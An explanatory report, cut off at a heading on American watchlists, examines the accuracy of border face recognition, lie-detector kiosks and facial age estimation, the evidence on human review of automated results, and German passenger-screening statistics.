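A border agency will seldom tell a traveller who disputes a match how often the software makes that kind of mistake, but public laboratories test much of the same software. For face recognition, the main laboratory is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs algorithms submitted by their developers on millions of government photographs. These tests are strong evidence of how accurate the algorithms are in the laboratory, but weaker evidence of how accurate they are in a passport hall, where the cameras, lighting and travellers differ. There is little evidence of any kind about the accuracy of lie detectors.

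### From two photographs to a decision

A face matcher converts each photograph into a template, a list of numbers describing the face. It then compares two templates to calculate a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. In the lecture *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) points out that the system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy. Two agencies can therefore buy the same algorithm and wrongly flag very different numbers of people.

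The software can make two kinds of error:

- A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score T or more. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of all comparisons between different people that end this way.
- A false non-match occurs when two photographs of the same person score below T. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that end this way.

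Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches. An agency worried about impostors at an e-gate will set it high and accept that some honest passport holders must queue for an officer. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this choice, so testers usually fix one error rate and report the other. For example, they might report how often an algorithm fails to recognise people when its threshold allows one false match in a million comparisons.

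The age of the software matters too. Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them strongly. An agency that still runs an old algorithm does not benefit from this progress, however good the latest test results are. The errors that remain in good modern software mostly involve very poor images, long gaps between photographs, children and injuries.

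### Searching a gallery of faces

An e-gate's comparison is one-to-one. A watchlist check is a one-to-many search of a whole gallery of stored faces, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. If the gallery holds N people, the probability that a search for someone who is not in it returns at least one wrong person is

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

where FPIR stands for false positive identification rate. When N × FMR is small, this is close to N × FMR.

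Grother gives the example of a casino that checks visitors against a list of 500 known cheats, with a false match rate of one in a million. Each honest visitor has about a 500 in a million, or 1 in 2,000, chance of being wrongly flagged, which means about five false alarms a day if 10,000 people visit. By the same calculation, a watchlist of 100,000 faces at the same setting would wrongly flag nearly one innocent traveller in ten. A border agency would have to raise the match threshold to reduce these false alarms, and would then miss more of the people it wants to find. With some algorithms, however, the false positive rate stays roughly constant as the watchlist grows, so testers have to measure one-to-many performance separately.

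Matching a face is much easier when the gallery of photographs is small. In 2021 NIST tested one-to-many matching for boarding aircraft and concluded that with the more accurate algorithms "passengers can board many flights with no errors". This result does not carry over to a search of millions of visa photographs.

Agencies can also search without a threshold. The software then returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps eight, for an official to examine. If the person is not in the gallery, all eight are wrong. Grother describes the algorithm's false alarm rate in this mode as 100 per cent, because only the official can prevent a false identification. A traveller who learns that "the system matched" her to a wanted person should ask whether the match passed a threshold or simply appeared on such a list.

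### What recent laboratory tests found

The best algorithms have improved greatly. *Biometric Identification Technologies* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, summarises NIST's results for searches of good-quality portraits. The leading algorithms failed to find the right person 4.1 per cent of the time in 2014, 0.23 per cent in 2018 and 0.1 per cent in early 2020, when the gallery held 12 million people. The trade publication ID Tech reported in *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (July 2024) that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 per cent of people at a threshold that produced one false positive in 1,000 searches. The 2020 and 2024 figures come from different tests, so the slightly higher miss rate does not mean that the technology got worse.

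Grother goes further, stating in June 2026 that a face search will succeed every time under certain conditions. The agency must use a recent leading algorithm, and the gallery must contain an unmanipulated photograph of the person that is not too old. The image must also fall within what he calls the capture envelope, the range of poses, lighting, sharpness and similar factors for which the software works. He adds caveats about twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks and demographic differences. About 0.7 per cent of Americans are identical twins, and face recognition often cannot tell them apart.

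Photographs taken outside the software's operating range can cause false matches as well as missed ones. Turning the head away from the camera raises both error rates, and tiny, blurred images can give two strangers a high similarity score. A poor photograph can therefore lead to a false accusation as well as a failed search.

The time between photographs affects the accuracy of face recognition, especially for children. NIST ran 3.8 million searches, comparing photographs taken at US border entry with a gallery of 1.6 million people. When the stored photograph was taken in a child's early teens and the search was made ten years later, a 2024 algorithm from the American company Clearview AI missed 15.5 per cent of girls and 22.3 per cent of boys. Recognition worked best for people aged 30 to 60, though some other algorithms did much better with teenagers. A student who was photographed at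 13 and returns at 23 is therefore far more likely to go unmatched than her mother, even though neither has done anything suspicious.

### Why some groups face more false matches

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested nearly 200 algorithms and found higher false match rates for women, for East Asians and Africans, and for the old and the very young. The gaps varied widely between algorithms. These results are too old to describe current software, but the problem remains. GAO reported in 2024 that the best systems had almost eliminated differences in false negatives in laboratory tests, while differences in false positives had shrunk but not disappeared. NIST officials named elderly East Asian and East African women as groups with higher false positive rates.

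According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false negatives depend strongly on image quality. They can occur when a photograph underexposes dark skin or when the camera is not adjusted for a very tall person. False positives occur even in pristine photographs, so better photography will not eliminate them. They arise because two people's faces are similar in shape or because an algorithm gives systematically higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from some groups. Developers may have trained the algorithm on too few faces from those groups.

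NIST measures false match rates by comparing high-quality portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, using one global threshold for each algorithm. Grother reports results for men aged 20 to 35 with one recent algorithm. At a threshold meant to give about one false match in 33,000 comparisons, the algorithm falsely matched two Polish-born men about once in 24,000 comparisons and two Ghanaian-born men about once in 1,550.

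The differences can be larger in one-to-many searches. In another NIST test, which compared border-crossing photographs with visa photographs, the testers set each algorithm's threshold to give about one false positive in 500 searches of eastern European women. At that setting, one algorithm gave a false positive in 1 of every 16 searches of East Asian women, but in only about 1 of every 1,300 searches of eastern European men. Grother advises agencies to avoid algorithms with gaps like this, which implies that agencies can choose between algorithms. A traveller who knew which algorithm the border agency used could look up whether it had such a gap.

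The contents of the gallery can widen a gap further. Grother gives a simplified case with a gallery of 20,000 people from group A and 80,000 from group B. The algorithm never confuses the groups, but falsely matches two members of A once in 100,000 comparisons and two members of B once in 10 million. If officials search for 1,000 innocent people from each group, they can expect

- group A: 1,000 × 20,000 × 0.00001 = 200 false positives;
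- group B: 1,000 × 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 8 false positives.

Members of A make up a fifth of the gallery but suffer 25 times as many errors. If officials added many more members of A to the gallery, each innocent traveller from that group would face an even higher risk, although the algorithm had not changed. A watchlist that concentrates on a few nationalities also raises the risk for innocent travellers of those nationalities.

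### From the laboratory to the passport hall

GAO distinguishes three kinds of test. A technology test, such as NIST's, runs an algorithm on stored images. A scenario test sends volunteers through a mock-up of the place where an agency would use the system. An operational test examines the complete system in use. Each test adds sources of error that the previous one left out, including the camera, the queue and the staff.

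In scenario tests of face masks by the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) Science and Technology Directorate, the median system identified about 77 per cent of the volunteers and the best identified 96 per cent. A border agency that cites the best system's result while using an average one would greatly understate how many masked travellers will have trouble. These figures measure missed matches, so they don't show how often a masked traveller is matched to a stranger.

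These tests are too small to show conclusively whether the software is biased. DHS officials told GAO that even a test with nearly 1,000 volunteers may include too few people from a small minority to support firm conclusions about that group. Some people also don't volunteer because of their religion or distrust of the government, and the software may work differently for them.

GAO found that researchers have studied differences in accuracy between groups much less in real settings than in laboratories. Tests at airport checkpoints typically do not record details such as travellers' race or ethnicity. Asking every passenger for this information would be intrusive, and a DHS official objected that guessing it from appearance could build bias into the data. NIST officials said that laboratory results give insight into how an algorithm will perform in use but cannot predict it exactly, because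 the population will be different. A laboratory test can show that an algorithm confuses East Asian women unusually often, but not how many of them a particular airport has wrongly stopped.

Outside bodies have trouble supplying the missing information. GAO asked researchers, advocacy groups, companies and officials about the effects of these systems, and 24 of the 35 who commented on this point said that users of the technology do not tell the public how well it performs across populations. Wrongful arrests give some idea of the harm. By March 2026, at least nine documented cases in the United States had been linked to face recognition errors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases because there is no complete count of police searches or the arrests that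 followed.

### Lie detectors for travellers

Face matching has a right answer, because two photographs either show the same person or do not, whereas lie detection requires inferring a person's mental state from their behaviour.

The best-known European example is iBorderCtrl, a research project that the EU funded from 2016 to 2019. Some of its documents later became the subject of a disclosure lawsuit. Before the journey, a traveller would sit at a webcam and answer questions from an animated border guard. Software would analyse small movements of her face and head and calculate how likely she was to be lying. The lie detector's developers tested it on about 30 volunteers in a mock airport interview about the contents of a suitcase. Some had packed it innocently and told the truth, while others had to lie. The software classified roughly three in four correctly, with similar results for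 liars and truth-tellers.

If a sample of 30 independent results gives an accuracy of 75 per cent, the true figure could plausibly be below 60 or above 85. The volunteers also lied because researchers told them to, and they did not risk deportation if they failed. A journalist who tried the system at the Hungarian border in 2019 answered all 16 questions honestly, and it judged four of the answers to be lies. One interview proves little, but four errors in 16 answers is consistent with an error rate of one in four.

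Researchers at the University of Arizona developed AVATAR, a kiosk where an animated officer on a screen asks questions while sensors record the traveller's voice, face and eye movements. The US Department of Homeland Security tried it at a border crossing in Nogales, Arizona. One of the developers said in 2018 that it was usually right 60 to 75 per cent of the time, and occasionally 80 per cent. Those figures depend on experiments in which the researchers knew who was lying. A trial with real travellers can show that people will use a kiosk, but it cannot measure accuracy unless somebody later establishes who lied.

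Many psychologists object to the basic idea of detecting lies from faces and voices. Decades of research have found no facial movement or tone of voice that reliably accompanies lying, and the cues that do exist are weak. People may fidget or avoid eye contact because they are tired, frightened or autistic, or because of manners they learned at home. Someone fleeing persecution has more reason than most to be nervous in front of a border guard. A model trained on a few dozen volunteers may also learn their habits instead of general signs of deceit.

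The developers of iBorderCtrl replied that its score would be one indicator among several, that a human guard would make the decision, and that more data would improve accuracy. AVATAR's developers compared their kiosk with people, who do little better than chance at spotting lies. That comparison is fair up to a point, since a pooled analysis of about 200 experiments put human accuracy at 54 per cent. However, a guard questions only a few travellers closely, while a kiosk can rate all of them. More data will not help much if the outward signs the software looks for do not exist.

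### Estimating the age of asylum seekers

Britain plans to use a different kind of face analysis on asylum seekers who arrive without documents and say they are children. The software estimates a person's age from one photograph and does not identify them. Its developers train it on photographs of people whose ages they know. If officials wrongly treat a child as an adult, the child may have to share a room with adult strangers and may face detention or removal. The opposite error may place an adult in a school or children's home.

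The technology is not yet in operational use, according to the Home Office guide *Facial age estimation* (May 2026). The department was testing it throughout 2026 and intended to introduce it at the border in 2027. When ministers announced the plan in July 2025, their target was 2026, according to EIN's *Home Office to trial AI estimation tool for assessing age*. The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from Cognitec, a German company.

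NIST has tested this type of software on about 11 million photographs from US visas, border crossings, immigration offices and police arrests. Testers usually report the mean absolute error, the average gap between real and estimated age in either direction. The best figure for visa photographs has fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1 since NIST began these tests in 2014. At ages 16 to 18, where the decision matters most, the Home Office puts the error of even the top systems at around 2.5 years, so a 16-year-old could be assessed as an adult of 18 and a half.

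Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*, a journalistic investigation published in June 2026, analysed NIST's April 2026 data for Cognitec's system. On photographs from the US border, the software classed more than two thirds of 16-year-olds as adults. Across all four sets of photographs, it classed more than half of 16-year-old West Africans as over 18, compared with fewer than a quarter of 16-year-old eastern Europeans.

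The journalists also obtained a leaked Home Office test of software from seven companies, which the department had refused to release under freedom of information law. The best-performing software estimated 17-year-olds, on average, to be 18 or over. Its error for people from sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups, and for girls from the region it averaged 4.6 years. Sub-Saharan Africans were also the largest group whose age officials questioned in 2025. The report noted that trauma and hard journeys may make people look older, but the testers could not examine this systematically. NIST's photographs may not capture this effect either, because few of the people in them had recently crossed the Channel by small boat.

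The Home Office replies that officers will decide and that the estimate will only help them test their own judgement. Under its present rules, officers may treat someone as an adult without further inquiry only if two of them independently conclude that the person looks and behaves "significantly over 18". A spokesperson quoted in *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers' Faces for Age Checks* said that officials would always treat people whose age was uncertain as children until a further assessment, but did not explain how officials would use the software.

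The software's accuracy and usefulness both depend on the threshold. Shops often require proof of age from anyone whom such software estimates to be under 25, and the Home Office says officers could allow a similar margin. With a threshold of 25, the software would rarely class a 16-year-old as an adult. But it would also help little in the cases officers find hardest, because it would usually estimate a real 20-year-old to be under 25 too. With a threshold of 18, it would give a clear answer in many more cases but would often be wrong.

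Officers make many mistakes without software. From July to December 2025 they assessed 1,885 people as adults, and 17 per cent, or about 320, later turned out to be children, according to Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation*. Only just over half of the 1,885 had a full age assessment, so there may be other children nobody has identified. These errors are a good reason to give officers better tools. To show that this tool would help, the Home Office would need to test it on people whose true ages it could establish, comparing the decisions of officers who had seen its age estimate with those of officers who hadn't.

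The Home Office disbanded an advisory committee on age assessment days before announcing its AI plans. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the committee, told Lighthouse Reports he suspected this was because its members "would have been quite damning about it". EIN reported that a coalition of refugee and children's organisations has since called for strong safeguards. A wrongly classified child would need them because she probably has no birth certificate and cannot disprove the result with a better photograph.

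### Why most flags can be wrong

When the base rate is low, even accurate software can produce mostly false flags. Suppose 100,000 travellers pass through an airport, 10 of them are wanted by the police, and the software flags 99 per cent of wanted people and 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag about 10 wanted people and about 1,000 others, so only about 1 flag in 100 will be correct.

In general, let p be the base rate, s the share of wanted people whom the system flags, and f the share of other people whom it flags. Then

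precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a lie detector with an accuracy of 75 per cent screens about 100,000 travellers, 100 of whom are lying about something that matters. It catches 75 liars, misses 25 and wrongly flags about 25,000 honest people.

| | Watchlist match | Lie detector |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers screened | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| People the system looks for | 10 | 100 |
| Error rate in each direction | 1% | 25% |
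| Correctly flagged | About 10 | 75 |
| Wrongly flagged | About 1,000 | About 25,000 |
| Precision | About 1% | About 0.3% |

The lie detector does worse even though it has ten times as many people to find. If officers questioned each flagged traveller for ten minutes, they would spend more than 4,000 hours on honest travellers to find 75 liars, and they would have a strong incentive to hurry.

For half of the watchlist flags to be correct, the agency would have to cut the false positive rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000 while still catching nearly all the wanted people. Good face matchers can do this with clear photographs and a suitable threshold, at least in the laboratory and for some groups. No published trial suggests that a lie detector could come close to this. Officers can also improve precision by checking each flag against independent evidence, such as fingerprints. If that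 check cleared 99 per cent of the 1,000 innocent travellers flagged, about 10 would remain with the 10 wanted people.

The share of flags that are right depends on the base rate as well as the software. If 20,000 of a consulate's 100,000 applicants would overstay, a test with the same 1 per cent error rates would correctly flag about 19,800 of them and wrongly flag 800 other people, so 96 per cent of its flags would be right. An agency can therefore truthfully describe a system as 99 per cent accurate whether nearly all of its flags are right or nearly all are wrong.

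### Using an accuracy figure in a challenge

In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a large supplier of border technology, announced that its algorithm had achieved top performance in NIST's latest one-to-many test. Such a result helps an agency to choose a supplier. For a woman whom a border system has just matched to a wanted person, a ranking is of little use, because it shows only that other algorithms did worse. To judge how much weight her match deserves, she would need to know

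- which version of the algorithm the agency runs, and at what threshold;
- her similarity score and the two photographs behind it;
- how many people are in the gallery;
- how often the algorithm falsely matches people of her sex, age and origin;
- what share of the agency's past flags proved correct.

NIST publishes group error rates for the algorithms it tests, so she could find the fourth item herself if the agency told her the first. Only the agency has the rest. The agency's record of past flags would be the most useful because, unlike a laboratory test, it reflects the real base rate, cameras and travellers.

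If 99 flags in 100 are wrong, an officer has no good reason to detain someone on a flag alone, so statistics like these can trigger a review. But to overturn the result, a traveller needs evidence about herself, and how easily she can get it depends on the kind of system. Her fingerprints can refute a false face match within minutes. A teenager whom the software classifies as an adult may have to wait for a full age assessment. An honest traveller flagged by a lie detector has no comparable test to ask for, even though her flag is the least likely of the three to be right.

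## Experiments on human review of automated results

Governments answer most objections about error rates by saying that an official makes the final decision, as the Home Office did over facial age estimation. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping "a human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard in American plans for public-sector AI. If reviewers are good at spotting errors, they could clear most of the false flags that a low base rate produces.

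Psychologists have tested how people review automated results in controlled experiments, mostly with photographs of faces. No published experiment seems to have tested whether visa or asylum officers notice a wrong risk score, so the evidence relevant to those decisions comes from other professions.

### How well officers match unfamiliar faces

An officer who reviews a face match needs to be able to match faces without the software. White, Kemp and colleagues tested 30 passport-issuing officers at their desks in Sydney (*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, 2014). Students came up one at a time with a numbered card. The officer typed in the number, saw a photograph for up to ten seconds and decided whether it showed the student. The students did not know whether the photograph was theirs, so their behaviour could not reveal the answer. Officers wrongly rejected 6 per cent of the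 valid photographs and accepted 14 per cent of the false ones.

This test was easier than real passport work because the valid photographs were only days old and the researchers had to pick each "impostor" from a small, varied group of students, whereas a real impostor can look for the passport of someone similar. In a second test, which used older photographs, 27 officers did no better overall than 38 students. Experience made no difference in either test, but some officers made no errors while others scored below 70 per cent on tasks where guessing would give 50. White and colleagues suggest that officers do not improve with practice because they rarely find out whether they were right.

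Reviewing the results of a one-to-many search is harder still. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), participants saw an applicant's photograph and eight similar faces that software had picked from more than a million passport photographs. In half the trials, one of the eight was an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find it or say that it was absent. The 24 passport officers who checked such lists at work were right 48 per cent of the time, the same rate as a group of 48 untrained people. Seven specialist facial examiners were right 69 per cent of the time.

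The specialists missed the applicant's photograph as often as everyone else, but they were less likely to pick a wrong face, the error that harms innocent people. There were only seven specialists, and the experiment cannot show whether their advantage came from training or natural ability.

A morphed passport photograph blends two people's faces so that both can travel on the document. The University of Reading's *Man vs Machine* reports that border guards tested on comparing suspect photographs with a trusted live image were right 64.7 per cent of the time and face comparison experts 72.6 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

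### How a stated result changes a reviewer's judgment

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured it with 376 paid volunteers in Maryland, excluding 33 who misjudged photographs of celebrities. The others judged 12 difficult pairs of faces. A control group saw only the faces. The rest also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer or a human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels did not indicate the right answer.

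| Label shown with the faces | Share of pairs of strangers judged "same" | Share of true matches judged "same" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Overall accuracy stayed between 73 and 75 per cent, so a test that reported only accuracy would have missed the effect. Howard and his co-authors used signal detection theory to separate a person's ability to tell faces apart from their readiness to declare a match. Let H be the share of true matches judged "same", F the share of pairs of strangers judged "same", and z the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

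sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The volunteers required less similarity to declare a match when the label was "same person", as their criterion fell from 0.27 with "different people" to 0.05 with "same person". Their sensitivity, or ability to tell faces apart, did not differ reliably between the two labels.

The label had almost the same effect whether volunteers believed it came from a computer or a person, although more of them said they distrusted other people's judgment than a computer's. A second officer who sees a colleague's conclusion may therefore be swayed about as much as one who sees the software's.

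The effect was moderate, and volunteers still rejected a false "same person" label three times in four. In the earlier watchlist example, software flagged about 1,000 innocent travellers and 10 wanted people. Reviewers with these error rates would clear about 750 of the innocent travellers but confirm the other 250, along with about 7 of the wanted people, so 97 per cent of the confirmed matches would be wrong.

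Telling reviewers to disregard the software does not stop it from influencing them. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), Fysh and Bindemann found that labels influenced people even when the instructions were to ignore them. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that labels have more influence when the faces are harder to compare.

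### Whether overseers correct a discriminatory system

In risk scoring, unlike face matching, the reviewer cannot see the right answer. The closest large experiment comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money.

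About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make participants more cautious. They followed both systems to the same extent, and chose the better-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time even when the grades differed clearly. The grades still affected the outcome. Professionals who decided without AI somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led to discrimination against women and Italians. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough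 to prevent discrimination.

The low rate of agreement shows that overseers can reject a lot of advice without correcting the errors that matter. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias. However, participants had a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice, because they earned more if their chosen applicant performed well and most would have earned more by always following either system. Visa officers who must treat applicants equally have different duties, but they may also have targets for refusing likely overstayers.

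Selective acceptance is the tendency to follow advice that agrees with one's existing views and reject advice that does not. For example, a consular officer who already distrusts applicants from one country might accept their high risk ratings and question their low ones. Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants overrode the fair AI to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred. But these preferences influenced choices just as much without an AI as with either AI. The experiment therefore shows that adding software does not remove a reviewer's prejudice, but it does not show that software strengthens it.

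### Time, effort and missing evidence

Officers at passport control may have a target of 40 to 70 seconds per traveller. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 American adults pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants judged whether the faces matched, then saw the answer of a simulated system that was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and could change their own. Seeing the system's answer raised their accuracy from 65 to 79 per cent, and the gain was largest when they had only two seconds.

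That average hides the results for pairs the system got wrong. Accuracy on those pairs fell by 44 per cent from its starting level after a two-second view and by 31 per cent after a ten-second view. The difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because the system made only two errors at each speed. At every speed, participants abandoned correct judgments to follow a wrong result. They switched to the wrong answer in 33 per cent of cases where they had been guessing and in under 7 per cent where they had felt definite.

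Participants also overruled the system when it was right, so they never reached its accuracy. In the three experiments reported in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), people likewise often failed to dismiss wrong results. As a group they did not outperform the AI, although some individuals did.

Rejecting a result may also take more effort than accepting it. An officer who rejects a flag may have to write an explanation and take the blame if the traveller later causes harm. Users of the Home Office's IPIC enforcement tool, for example, reportedly must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Such rules plausibly encourage agreement, but none of these experiments tested them. On the other hand, Howard and his co-authors suggest that staff who see many honest travellers fail a face match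 may get used to overruling the machine.

Finally, a reviewer may see only the evidence that the system has selected. In the passport-list experiment, software searched the whole gallery for the faces that were easiest to confuse, so the officer received an unusually difficult set. If the right person is not among the eight faces shown, even a careful officer cannot find them.

Written summaries create a similar problem. The Home Office has introduced a tool that summarises asylum interviews and another that searches country information. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, warn that both generate new text and can omit facts relevant to a claim. A caseworker who reads only the summary cannot tell whether it omits an account of torture. In the Home Office's evaluation, 23 per cent of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the tools' output, according to Open Rights Group's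 *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026). This figure measures caseworkers' trust in the tools, not how often a summary changed a decision.

### How far a laboratory resembles a border desk

Several features of the experiments make reviewers look better than they would be at work. In most tests, half the pairs show different people, but few travellers carry someone else's passport. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) summarises research in which people missed a quarter of false identities when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly half of false identities when a tenth were. Border shifts are also longer than experiments, and in one study of a long task, neither enforced rest nor switching desks maintained reviewers' accuracy (*Face matching in a long task: enforced rest and desk-switching cannot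 maintain identification accuracy*).

Other features of these experiments make reviewers look worse. A border guard can question the traveller, feel the passport's paper, check fingerprints or telephone a colleague, while a volunteer has only two cropped photographs. Fabritius (2024), in *'When something doesn't fit the story'*, treats the decision whether to let someone travel on as the central one in Finnish border checks. That decision draws on much more than a face. Volunteers also have little reason to try hard, since nobody suffers if they are wrong.

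People's motivation and expertise seem to affect automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine of the studies it collected and no sign of it in four others. All four used experts doing tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. Among the nine, the studies with experts on familiar tasks found much weaker evidence of the bias.

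The experiments apply best to a quick visual check of a face match, where experienced officers performed no better than students. They apply less well to a case that an officer investigates over several days with documents and an interview.

### Whether oversight rules excuse flawed tools

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human review can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 40 such policies and found two flaws. People cannot perform the oversight the policies expect, and by assuming that they can, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial tools. An agency can adopt software it could not defend on accuracy alone, promise that an official will catch the errors, and blame that official for any that get through. Green wants agencies to show in advance that an algorithm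 suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then submit both claims to public review.

Defenders of human review reply that trained people with independent evidence do catch errors. The facial examiners made far fewer mistakes than ordinary passport officers. An article in The Parliament Magazine cites child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. Officials who check airline passenger data by hand discard many of the software's matches. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) found people at the US Military Academy less susceptible to automation bias than the general public, and attributed this to their training in decision-making.

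This reply only partly answers Green's first point, because even the examiners were wrong in three cases out of ten. It answers the second only if the agency has tested its own reviewers. Either a facial examiner with an hour to spare or a tired guard with ten seconds could satisfy a rule that only requires an officer to check each result. Removing the officer would not help the traveller, since many false matches would then go uncorrected. Green's argument is strongest against using the officer's presence as proof that the system is safe.

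### What made review more effective

Choosing the right reviewers brought the clearest improvement. Scores on the passport lists ranged from 20 to 85 per cent and did not rise with years of service, so an agency would gain more by testing staff than by relying on seniority. White and colleagues also report that training with feedback produces modest gains. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study asked for similar feedback on how their decisions turned out, and for guidance on when to override the software.

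Reviewers should also form their own view before they see the automated result. Hua and colleagues found that this is not enough if reviewers can then change their answer, because many participants gave up a correct one. They cite earlier research in which a person and an algorithm judged faces separately and a formula combined their judgments. The combination was more accurate than either alone. At a border, a second officer could compare the two judgments and investigate any disagreement.

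The way software presents its result has a smaller effect. Mueller and colleagues gave 54 Londoners a similarity score with each pair of faces and gave another 56 only the verdict "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved equally, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match" and so missed more impostors. Mueller's system made no errors, so this experiment could not test whether scores help people catch them. With Kokje's system, which did make errors, similarity ratings did not help participants reject them.

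Independent evidence probably matters most when the reviewer cannot judge the result just by looking at it. A reviewer with a full interview transcript can find an omission in a summary, but a visa officer who receives a risk rating without reasons has nothing comparable to check it against.

An agency cannot show that review works just by citing how many results its officers overturn, because participants in these experiments overturned correct results as well as wrong ones. For face searches, White and colleagues suggest a better measure: insert known matches into officers' ordinary work and count how many they find. An agency could do the same with known false matches to learn how often its officers clear an innocent traveller.

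## Records from running systems: passenger hits, watchlist complaints and missing exits

Border agencies seldom publish tests of how well their officers catch errors, but some publish how many travellers their software flags and how many of those flags are confirmed when checked. Where an agency publishes nothing, complaints give some idea of what goes wrong. Both kinds of record come from real passengers and queues, which laboratory tests leave out. But the agency chooses what to count, and only some people with a grievance complain.

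### Airline passengers flagged in Germany

Germany's Passenger Information Unit, part of the Federal Criminal Police Office, checks airline bookings against police databases and against risk profiles it calls "patterns". The government reports the results in written answers to Die Linke, an opposition party. *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (Bundestag, 2026) covers 2025, and *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (Bundestag, 2025) covers 2024.

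| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers screened (frequent flyers may count more than once) | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from database hits | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from pattern hits | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases passed on after review | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Share of cases discarded | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Passengers found and confirmed as the person sought | 10,426 | 12,819 |
| Arrests among them | 1,525 | 1,556 |

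A case covers one passenger on one flight, however many hits the software produces. In 2025 there were 247,042 cases, about one for every 700 passengers. Officials reviewed them all and passed on 100,406 to the police or customs, so they discarded

1 − 100,406 / 247,042 = 59.4 per cent.

The share was even higher across the EU in 2018 and 2019, when reviewers discarded the hits for at least five out of six people flagged. The Court of Justice cited this figure when it restricted passenger screening in 2022. Bookings often contain little more than a name, so namesakes probably account for many of the discarded hits.

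The precision of the German software depends on what counts as a correct flag. Officers met and identified the person sought in 12,819 cases, or 5 per cent of the total. If every case that reviewers forwarded was correct, precision would be 41 per cent. The true figure is probably between the two, but the government cannot narrow the range because it has not evaluated the outcomes of 76,204 hits on property alerts, which cover objects such as stolen passports. A traveller can innocently trigger one of these alerts by using a passport that she reported lost and later found.

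Leaving out the property alerts gives a better picture. If the government counts those hits in the same way as cases, about 24,000 of the cases passed on in 2025 concerned wanted people or patterns, and officers found the right person in about half. The other half were not all mistakes, because, as Die Linke points out, some people book a flight and never take it.

These reviewers appear to do better than the volunteers and passport officers in the face-matching experiments, and they have some advantages. They can compare a booking with a police record instead of relying on their eyes. If all 100 of the unit's staff reviewed hits, each would handle about 11 cases per working day, while a passport officer may have about a minute per traveller. A high discard rate alone does not show that reviewers discard the right cases, and nobody has published how many wanted people they let through by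 mistake.

The figures are least informative about innocent passengers. The government counts only passengers whom officers confirmed as the person sought, which leaves out anyone they stopped, questioned and released as the wrong person. It also does not say how many of the cases passed on came from patterns. Passengers who fit a pattern would find a flag hardest to rebut, because they cannot clear it up with a passport as someone who shares a wanted man's name can. In October 2025 the unit was using 83 patterns, one of which had run for 1,393 days.

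### Seeking redress from American watchlists

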